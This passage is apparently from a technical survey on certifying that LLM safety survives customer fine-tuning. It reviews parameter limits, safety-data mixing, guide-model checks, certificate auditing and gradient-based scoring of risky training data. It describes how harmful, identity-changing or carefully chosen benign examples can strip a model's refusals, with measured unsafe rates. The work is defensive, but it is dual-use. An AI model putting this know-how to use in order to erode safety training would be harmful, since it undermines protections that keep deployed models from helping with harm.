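A short calculation turns the gap into an unsafe rate. Suppose that the ideal answers are all safe and that the model gives unsafe answers to a prompt with probability h. Only 1 − h is left for the safe answers, so the gap on that prompt is at least −log(1 − h). Averaging over prompts gives

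H(θ) ≤ 1 − e^(−Γ(θ)),

provided that the model samples at a temperature of 1 and the test uses the same prompts. A tolerance of 5% therefore requires a gap of at most 0.051 for a whole answer.

Chen, Shen and colleagues assume that L_s exists but do not estimate it. A different paper, *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), avoids the problem by adding random noise to the weights. If every parameter gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average safety score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(σ√(2π)), however erratic the original model is. A stronger version of the result limits the average unsafe rate after the parameters have moved by a distance d:

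H_σ(θ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(H_σ(θ0)) + d/σ).

Here H_σ is the unsafe rate averaged over the noise, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Chen, Wei and colleagues showed that Qwen2.5-7B with noise of σ = 0.003 still answers at least 90% of AdvBench requests safely. Suppose, more optimistically, that the noisy model's unsafe rate is 1% and the tolerance is 5%. The parameters may then move by up to 0.003 × (2.33 − 1.64), or about 0.002.

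Gradient clipping can enforce such a limit. It shortens any gradient longer than a chosen length C, so one plain gradient step of size η moves the parameters by at most ηC, and T steps move them by at most ηTC. In their experiments, Chen, Shen and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples for three epochs with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.00001, or 3,750 steps. With C = 1, plain gradient descent could move the model by up to 0.0375, about 18 times the limit, so the guarantee would cover only the first 204 steps.

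The fine-tuning runs used Adam, which rescales each parameter's step, so clipping gradients does little to limit how far the parameters move. If each of the 8.4 million LoRA parameters moves by up to the learning rate at every step, the total distance can reach 109, and Adam's strict worst case is several times higher. To enforce a limit with Adam, a provider would have to measure the total change after each step and shrink it whenever it exceeded the limit.

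The permitted distance of 0.002 is tiny compared with the noise, which moves a model with 7 billion parameters by about 250. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the source of the fourth-power argument described earlier, gives a formula that explains the contrast. For a small change of a given length near a model with ideal safety, the damage is proportional to the average eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix if the direction is random, and to the largest eigenvalue in the worst direction. If a few directions account for most of the curvature, random noise misses them almost entirely, but a guarantee for any data has to allow for movement straight along them. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that a short move in the worst direction destroyed all the abilities they tested.

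The guarantee also covers only the average score over the noise. A provider could draw new noise for each request, but this is slow. If it adds noise once and deploys that single model, it needs a further bound on how much the score from one draw can differ from the average. The paper's bound uses the Lipschitz constant of the score without noise, which is not finite for a score built from yes-or-no judgements.

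The permitted movement grows in direct proportion to the noise level σ. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B tolerated nearly twice as much noise as the 7B model. They also trained a GPT-2 model of 127 million parameters with noise of σ = 0.01, which made it tolerate more noise and lose less in later fine-tuning on Alpaca. Covering a movement of 109, however, would require a σ of about 160.

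### When a Wasserstein bound is tighter

The movement limit bounds the distance from the starting model, while the earlier step-by-step Wasserstein bound limits the distance from the model trained on the reference data. If those two models are equally safe, the smaller bound gives the better certificate. The table uses the earlier invented values (a step size of 0.01 and all other constants equal to 1) and C = 1.

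| Steps | Movement limit | Wasserstein bound | Wasserstein bound is tighter if ρ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.28ρ | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.7ρ | 0.59 |
| 500 | 5 | 144ρ | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 21,000ρ | 0.00048 |

For short runs, the Wasserstein bound is tighter over a wide range of radii because it excludes movement that the reference data would also have caused. For long runs, its exponential growth makes it looser except at very small radii. Clipping the average gradient never increases the difference between two gradients, so both bounds hold for the same clipped run and the provider can use whichever is tighter.

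### Limiting the direction instead of the distance

GuardSpace, the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, keeps the activations on chosen harmful prompts unchanged and lets the parameters move any distance in directions that don't affect those activations. With Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on three tasks, GuardSpace had an average harmful score of 2.40%, compared with 8.13% for the best earlier method, and its accuracy was about 2 points higher.

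The exact protection has limited capacity. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 independent activation vectors leave no direction free for training. To keep a whole answer unchanged, the provider has to cover the tokens of the answer as well as the prompt. If each prompt and its answer total 120 tokens and all the activations are independent, the provider can protect about 34 prompts with their answers. To cover more, the provider would have to ignore directions in which the activations are small, which would make the protection approximate.

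### Keeping safety data in the training mix

A provider can also add safety examples to the customer's data and minimise

(loss on the task data) + λ · (loss on the safety data).

The original safety data are often unavailable, so Chen, Shen and colleagues allow for a substitute. Their first theorem bounds the gap on the original data. Let B be a limit on the size of the log-probability of any answer. With the constants from their proof, and total variation (TV) as defined earlier, the bound is

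Γ(θ) ≤ 2B/λ + 4B · TV(prompts) + 4B · TV(answers) + KL(answers).

The last three terms compare the original safety data with the substitute. The TV and Kullback–Leibler (KL) terms for answers are averages over the original prompts.

The first term comes from comparing the trained model with one that reproduces the substitute data exactly. Because the trained model minimises the total loss, λ times its extra loss on the safety data can't exceed the reduction in its task loss. That reduction is at most 2B for any task data. Because log-probabilities are never positive, the bound can be tightened to B, which halves the first term.

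The theorem, as printed, assumes that log-probabilities are at most B, which is true of every model with B = 0. The proof requires them to be at least −B, so that no answer is extremely improbable, and this makes B large. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the least likely of the 32,000^100 possible 100-token answers has a probability of at most 1/32,000^100. B is therefore at least 100 × log 32,000, or about 1,037.

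Even with the original safety data and the halved first term, a gap of 0.051 would require a λ of about 20,000, so the customer's data would make up one part in 20,000 of the mix. With substitute safety data, a 1% difference in the prompts adds about 41 to the bound, which allows an unsafe rate of practically 100%. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum.

Chen, Shen and colleagues tested the direction of these effects experimentally. They first trained the Llama-2-7B base model on Orca, a general instruction dataset with answers by GPT-4, which stood in for the safety data. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on other tasks while mixing in either Orca or a substitute. Orca preserved the original training best, and Alpaca prompts with GPT-4 answers preserved it better than the same prompts with answers from an older model. They measured only losses on Orca, not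 the rate of unsafe answers, so the results concern forgetting in general.

In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) tested the idea on safety itself. They prompt the model to write safety-related requests and then answer them. They filter the requests, use a guard model to find unsafe answers, and replace those with safe ones. The resulting examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning mix. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over five harmless tasks. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets.

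| Model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama3 | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

OLMo2 is the only one of these models with public training data. Its original safety data gave 0.60%, slightly worse than the generated data. BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe, so using a poor substitute for the original safety data can be worse than using no substitute.

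The theorem does little to explain these results. At a share of 10%, λ is 0.11, and even the halved first term is about 9,300 for a 100-token answer. Fang and colleagues argue that the mismatch terms are small because their data resemble OLMo2's original data. But the MAUVE scores were only 0.455 for requests and 0.646 for answers, and a MAUVE score doesn't bound total variation. For Llama3, most of the benefit came from replacing unsafe answers with corrected ones. Unprocessed data gave 5.91%, removing the unsafe answers gave 4.99%, and replacing them gave 0.58%.

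More safety data did not always help either. When the share of safety data increased from 10% to 30%, Llama3's unsafe rate on one set of jailbreak prompts rose from 0.86% to 8.07% after training on school mathematics. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so this result doesn't contradict it, but a provider can't assume that a larger λ is safer in practice.

### Checking answers with a frozen model

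The third approach leaves training alone and restricts what the service may output. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, call it domain certification. Their algorithm, VALID, pairs the large model with a small guide model trained only on text from the intended subject, such as medicine. The large model proposes an answer y to the prompt x, with probability p(y|x). The guide, which never receives the prompt, gives the same answer a probability G(y). If y has N tokens, the service returns it only if

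p(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where k sets the strictness. Otherwise the large model tries again, up to T times in all, and then the service declines to answer.

An answer can get through on a given attempt only if the large model had at most this probability of proposing it. Adding up the T attempts, the probability that the service returns y is at most

2^(kN) · T · G(y)

for every possible prompt, including jailbreaks. For example, let k = 5 and T = 1. If the guide gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, the service returns that answer with a probability of at most about 10^−30. If the guide gives each token a probability of 1 in 10, the formula exceeds 1 and restricts nothing.

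This bound still holds if the provider fine-tunes the large model on any data, as long as G, k and T stay fixed and the check uses the new model's actual sampling probabilities. Emde and colleagues state the bound for a fixed large model, but their proof requires only that the service samples from that model and scores the answer with the same probabilities. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, likewise note that the large model may be any pretrained model, with or without safety training.

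The bound applies to each answer separately, but the unsafe rate is the total probability of all unsafe answers. If an unsafe answer has 20 places where either of two words would do, it has about a million versions. Limiting each version to a probability of 10^−5 limits their total only to about 10, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 1. Emde and colleagues call the full sum intractable and instead report the largest bound over a sample of off-topic answers.

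Replacing kN with a fixed number K would properly bound the total at 2^K · T times the guide's probability of giving any unsafe answer. But the large model usually gives good answers a higher probability than the guide does. If it gives each token twice the probability that the guide does, accepting a 100-token answer requires K = 100. For a tolerance of 5%, the guide's total probability of an unsafe answer would then have to be below about 4 × 10^−32.

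VALID is also designed to keep a model on its subject rather than to make it safe. The guide ignores the prompt, so "once a year" passes whether the question is how often to file taxes or how often to shower. Emde and colleagues expect that the guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so dangerous medical advice could pass a medical guide. Zhang, Qian and colleagues tested this with convincing but false medical explanations, and found that VALID's guide was worse than an ordinary pretrained model at telling them from true ones.

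The two papers differ on how much the check reduces accuracy. Both tested Llama-3-8B on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, and counted an answer only if it was correct and passed the check. The table gives accuracy for two limits on the probability of any sampled off-topic answer.

| Test | No check | Limit of 10^−5 | Limit of 10^−10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, Emde and colleagues | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
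| VALID, Zhang, Qian and colleagues | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| Pretrained classifier as guide | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

Zhang, Qian and colleagues used more varied off-topic text, including chatbot conversations, which may explain part of the difference. Their classifier keeps almost all the accuracy, and the bound on each answer still holds. But the classifier's scores don't add up to 1 over all answers as probabilities do, so the total is even harder to bound.

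### What the guarantees cost

Chen, Shen and colleagues also proved limits on how much task performance the first two approaches give up. For mixed training, the extra task loss is at most

λ · Σ D(x) · KL(x),

where the sum covers prompts that appear in both the safety and task data, D(x) is the share of prompt x in the safety data, and KL(x) measures how much the two sets of answers to it differ. With no shared prompts, a model flexible enough to fit both datasets loses nothing. In their experiments, code had the least overlap with Orca and suffered the smallest loss. GR-SAP's costs were also mostly small, although Mistral's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, fell from 82.4% to 73.1%.

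According to their theorem for the parameter limit, training reduces the task loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2M), where g is the task gradient at the starting model and M is an upper bound on the curvature. The formula omits the permitted distance ε, but the proof takes a step of length ‖g‖/M, so the result holds only if ε is at least that large. With ‖g‖ = M = 1 and ε = 0.002, the formula gives a reduction of at least 0.5, but the model can reduce its loss by only about 0.002. In the experiments, a proximal penalty on movement also reduced task performance more than mixing in safety data did.

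| Approach | What it protects | What the provider must enforce | Cost at a useful level of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter limit | The whole safety test, averaged over noise | A cap on total movement, and noise in the weights | Almost all learning |
| Safety data in the mix | The probability of ideal safe answers | The weight λ, and training to the exact minimum | The task nearly disappears from the mix |
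| Frozen guide | Each off-topic answer separately | A check on every answer | Rejected answers, and no bound on the unsafe rate |

A Wasserstein certificate could improve on the parameter limit for short runs on data close to the reference, because there it permits more movement for the same proven rise in the unsafe rate. For long runs on unfamiliar data, mixing in well-chosen safety examples has worked best in experiments, but its theorem gives no useful bound at the weights people use in practice. A frozen guide suits a service with a narrow subject and short answers, and the provider can add it to a model that already has another kind of certificate.

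## Testing the certificate and finding out how loose it is

Fine-tuning on any one dataset in the transport ball and measuring the unsafe rate gives a lower limit on the worst case, while the certificate gives an upper limit, so

highest measured rate ≤ true worst case ≤ certified rate.

A measured rate above the certified one means that the proof, its constants or the software contains an error. A measured rate far below it can mean that the certificate is loose or that the search missed the worst datasets.

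### The testing procedure

1. Fix everything the retention claim names: the training procedure, seed, prompts, judge and radius.
2. Build a dataset and use a transport plan to confirm that it is in the ball.
3. Fine-tune on it and measure the unsafe rate.
4. Repeat with datasets chosen to do as much damage as possible, and keep the highest rate.
5. Test the worst model again on new prompts, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high.

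If the claim covers a wider population of requests, the last step needs a margin for sampling error. With a certified rate of 5% and 300 new prompts, 25 unsafe answers (8.3%) would refute the certificate with 99% confidence.

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) refuted a supposedly proved guarantee in this way. It tested a program that trains image classifiers with differential privacy, which limits how much one training example can change the distribution of trained models. The program's claimed limit, ε, was 0.21. The researchers trained 100,000 models on a set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled image. The loss on that image fell below a chosen threshold in 4,922 of the models trained on it and 174 of the others, which requires an ε of at least 2.79. The claimed limit was wrong because the program had mistakenly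 divided a sensitivity constant by the batch size.

Tramèr and colleagues had picked the image using a pilot study of 26,000 models, then discarded those models to keep the statistics valid. They point out that failing to refute the guarantee with this image would not have confirmed the guarantee.

A provider can also test the constants one at a time. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) ran privacy software twice with the same randomness, on datasets that differed in one person's data. They compared the software's declared sensitivity with the measured distance between its internal values, and found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. For a fine-tuning certificate, the provider would take the training gradients of two examples at the same parameters and divide the size of their difference by the distance between the examples. If any ratio exceeds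 β_z, that constant is wrong, even if every trained model is safe.

Such checks matter most when the certificate is loose, because a loose certificate hides small errors. *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024) describes a fault in software for private synthetic data that roughly doubled the true ε. The audit measured an ε of 2.03 when the claimed value was 1.0, and it could detect the fault only because its estimates were normally close to the true value. If the certified rise in the unsafe rate is 100 times the true rise, no safety test will reveal that a constant was halved by mistake.

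The software can be tested with claims known to be false. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains 26 neural networks with 206 planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find, and it exposed bugs in three leading verification programs. A version in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) consists entirely of false claims, so any reported proof probably indicates a bug. A provider could similarly test its own program on a radius that includes a file known to destroy refusals, and the program is faulty if it certifies that radius.

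### Why random datasets are a weak test

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on sets of 1,000 harmless examples from Dolly. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate of unsafe responses was 3.5% before fine-tuning and averaged 20% across models trained on three random sets. It was 86.5% after training on the examples their method scored as riskiest, and zero after training on those it scored as safest. A provider that tested only random sets would have seriously underestimated the worst case.

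Averaging explains much of this. Suppose the examples' effects on safety follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average effect in a random set of 1,000 examples typically differs from the overall average by about 0.03, while the average in the riskiest tenth of all examples is 1.75 higher than the overall average. Random sampling will almost never produce a set that risky, but a transport ball may contain one.

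### Scoring examples by risk

A better search estimates how much each example harms safety, then replaces reference examples with riskier ones, keeping the dataset inside the ball. These estimates don't have to be accurate for the test to be valid, because the provider trains on the resulting dataset and measures the unsafe rate directly.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, score each example by the direction in which it moves the model's parameters. They first fine-tune one copy of the model towards harmful behaviour and another towards safe behaviour, which gives a danger direction and a safety direction. For each example, they compute the update from one training step and measure how far it points in each direction. They then subtract the safety result from the danger result and sum the differences over the model's weight matrices.

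To test the scores, they ranked harmless examples by risk, formed five sets of 1,000 and fine-tuned a separate model on each. The table gives the unsafe rates (%) for one of their two danger directions.

| Model and data | Riskiest set | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.9 | 19.1 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
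| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 65.8 | 27.3 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 30.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The unsafe rate fell steadily from the riskiest set to the safest in 10 of 12 settings across both danger directions. Scores from Qwen3-8B also ranked data correctly for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, so a provider could run the search on a smaller model.

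The ordering makes the scores look somewhat better than they are. They depend heavily on which parameters are used to compute the gradients, and Wang and colleagues chose these separately for each setting. They sometimes rejected the most sensitive choice because its scores predicted the damage poorly. Only the most harmful set matters when testing a certificate, and other methods found a more harmful set in two of the six combinations of model and data. A provider should therefore try several scores.

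Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, use a related score to filter customers' data:

score(z) = g(∇ℓ(θ0; z)) · ∇S(θ0).

Here g is the optimiser's rule for turning a gradient into a step. S is the score the model gives "I" as the first word of its answer to a harmful prompt, minus the score it gives "Sure". An answer that begins with "I" is usually a refusal. This is close to the one-step φ used earlier, but S can still change when the unsafe rate is zero and φ assigns no risk to any example.

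They prove that the effect of leaving one example out of training equals the learning rate η times the average of this product over the models that training passes through, plus an error of order nη² for n steps. In practice, they compute the product only at the starting model and for a single harmful prompt, and the theorem does not cover this shortcut. The theorem also gives no value for the constant in the error, so the score cannot serve as a certificate.

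GradShield works well in experiments. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 openly harmful examples, and the resulting model had an unsafe rate of 98%. Filtering the data with GradShield reduced this to 1%, while filtering with the content classifier Llama Guard reduced it to 7%. They then replaced the harmful examples with 100 that change the assistant's identity, whose danger is harder to recognise from the text. The unsafe rate was 75% with no filter, 53% with Llama Guard and 1% with GradShield.

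A further test varied the share of openly harmful examples in a file of 1,000. The table gives unsafe rates in per cent.

| Harmful share | No filter | One round of filtering | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 1 | not needed |
| 30% | 98 | 2 | not needed |
| 50% | 98 | 26 | 1 |
| 70% | 99 | 45 | 0 |
| 90% | 97 | 95 | 25 |

These rates come from searching the answers to 100 questions for refusal phrases. One unsafe answer in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7%. The filter fails if the model used to compute the scores has already lost its safety behaviour.

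Scoring takes little computing time. GradShield adds about 25% to a four-epoch run. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight graphics processors. They kept the time down by computing gradients only for the last four layers of a small model. Removing the riskiest fifth of the examples reduced the success rate of one jailbreak attack on Qwen3-1.7B from 47.7% to 37%, while a filter that used a language model to judge the text left it at 47.3%. A provider can therefore search a very large pool of examples, and will spend most of its time on the training runs that follow.

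### Interpreting the gap

*It's Our Loss* (2024) says that when the measured privacy loss is far below the proved limit, either a stronger attack or a better proof may exist. The same ambiguity applies to voting ensembles, where the observed attacks mostly failed even with far more poison than the certificates covered.

For simpler models, one calculation can produce both a bound and an attack that nearly reaches it. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studied linear classifiers trained after a filter had removed outliers. Its algorithm repeatedly finds the most damaging example for the current model and updates the model on it. These examples form the attack, and the losses along the way give an approximate upper bound. On two image datasets with 30% poisoned data, the attacks produced errors of at most 4%, while the certified limits were 7%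 and 10%. For convex losses, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang proved that the gap in loss between attack and bound vanishes as the dataset grows.

Those limits assumed a filter that knew the true average of each class. When the filter had to estimate the averages from poisoned data, an attack raised the error on one dataset to 40%, above the 7% limit. A test should therefore use the complete service, including any filter that the customer's data can influence.

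For a language model, the rise in the unsafe rate inside a tiny ball may be too small to measure. The provider can instead search outside the ball for the closest dataset that breaks the tolerance. No valid certificate can have a radius that reaches this dataset, so its distance divided by the certified radius is an upper bound on how loose the certificate is. If the closest such dataset found is at a distance of 1 and the certified radius is 0.002, a perfect proof could enlarge the radius at most 500-fold.

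### How four loose bounds multiply

The earlier invented example had a margin of 4 percentage points and a certified radius of 0.002. Suppose each of its proved constants is 10 times too pessimistic, and the provider also overstates the distance to each upload by a factor of 10.

| Quantity | True value | Value in the certificate | Radius after this replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four quantities exact | – | – | 2 |
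| Change in the unsafe rate per unit of parameter movement, L | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Change in the gradient per unit of data distance, β | 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Curvature of the training loss, γ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Distance to an upload | d | 10d | 0.0002 |

With exact values, every example in a file of 10,000 could move by 2, but with all four loose values, only two examples could move by 1. The usable radius is 10,000 times smaller, and making any one of the four bounds exact would recover only a factor of 10.

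### Sources of slack and the price of removing them

A provider can replace the global constant with a local one that covers only the region the training run can reach. It must then either prove that the run stays in that region or stop any run that leaves it. If it relies on stopping runs, the guarantee holds only for runs that finish. Estimating the constant from samples makes the guarantee statistical. If none of 1,000 random pairs of examples exceeds a value K, the provider can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all pairs do, but the worst dataset in the ball may consist of exactly those pairs.

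The provider can get a tighter bound by analysing several layers together instead of multiplying their separate bounds, but this takes more computing time. A developer can also train a model with smaller constants. By changing the optimiser and capping the weights, Newhouse and colleagues reduced the Lipschitz bound of a small image classifier from 7,618.8 to 15.2 at the same accuracy of 45%. A fine-tuning service would have to train a new base model to do this, and the language models Newhouse and colleagues trained lost much of their accuracy when the bound was small.

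The ball also contains distributions that no customer would submit, such as a file in which one example has moved very far. The provider can forbid such moves with the infinite cost described earlier, but it then has to refuse any customer whose data require one. The regret formulation reduces the influence of extreme cases on training, but not on the proof.

Interval methods are loose because they let every parameter take its worst value at once. Training fewer parameters reduces this slack but also limits what the model can learn.

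The same problem arises if the provider certifies each test prompt separately. Suppose that for each of 100 prompts, fine-tuning on some dataset in the ball leads to an unsafe answer, but no single dataset does this for more than three prompts. Separate certificates would allow an unsafe rate of 100%, while a joint certificate could prove that the rate is at most 3%. The joint calculation is harder because it involves searching for one dataset that affects many prompts.

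### A decision rule for a fine-tuning service

If the upper bound on an upload's distance is within the certified radius, the provider should fine-tune with exactly the certified procedure, run its usual safety test and release the model if it passes. If the model clearly fails, the provider should withhold it and suspend the certificate for all customers until it finds the error.

An upload outside the radius may still be harmless. The provider can first remove the most distant examples and measure again. If the upload is still outside, the provider can follow the rule that Hu and colleagues propose. Under this rule, the provider fine-tunes on the full upload and releases the model if it passes the safety test. If it fails, the provider filters out the riskiest examples and tries again. If no version is both safe and useful after a fixed number of attempts, the provider rejects the request.

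The provider must test the model after each round of filtering. When Zhang and colleagues removed the riskiest fifth of 10,000 Dolly examples, Llama-3-8B's unsafe rate on one test fell from 79% to 60%, still far above the 12.75% before fine-tuning. The final test should use new prompts, since every retest gives an unsafe model another chance to pass. Hu and colleagues assume that the safety test is accurate and exclude backdoors, so the provider needs separate checks for both.

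The certified radius may also be too small to admit any useful dataset. To find out before building a service around it, the provider can split its reference data randomly in half and measure the distance between the halves. If this distance exceeds the radius, new data from the same source will almost never qualify. In that case, the provider should not advertise the service as certified and should treat every upload as outside the ball. It can still limit the learning rate and number of steps, add safety examples that have worked in its own tests, and release only models that pass testing.
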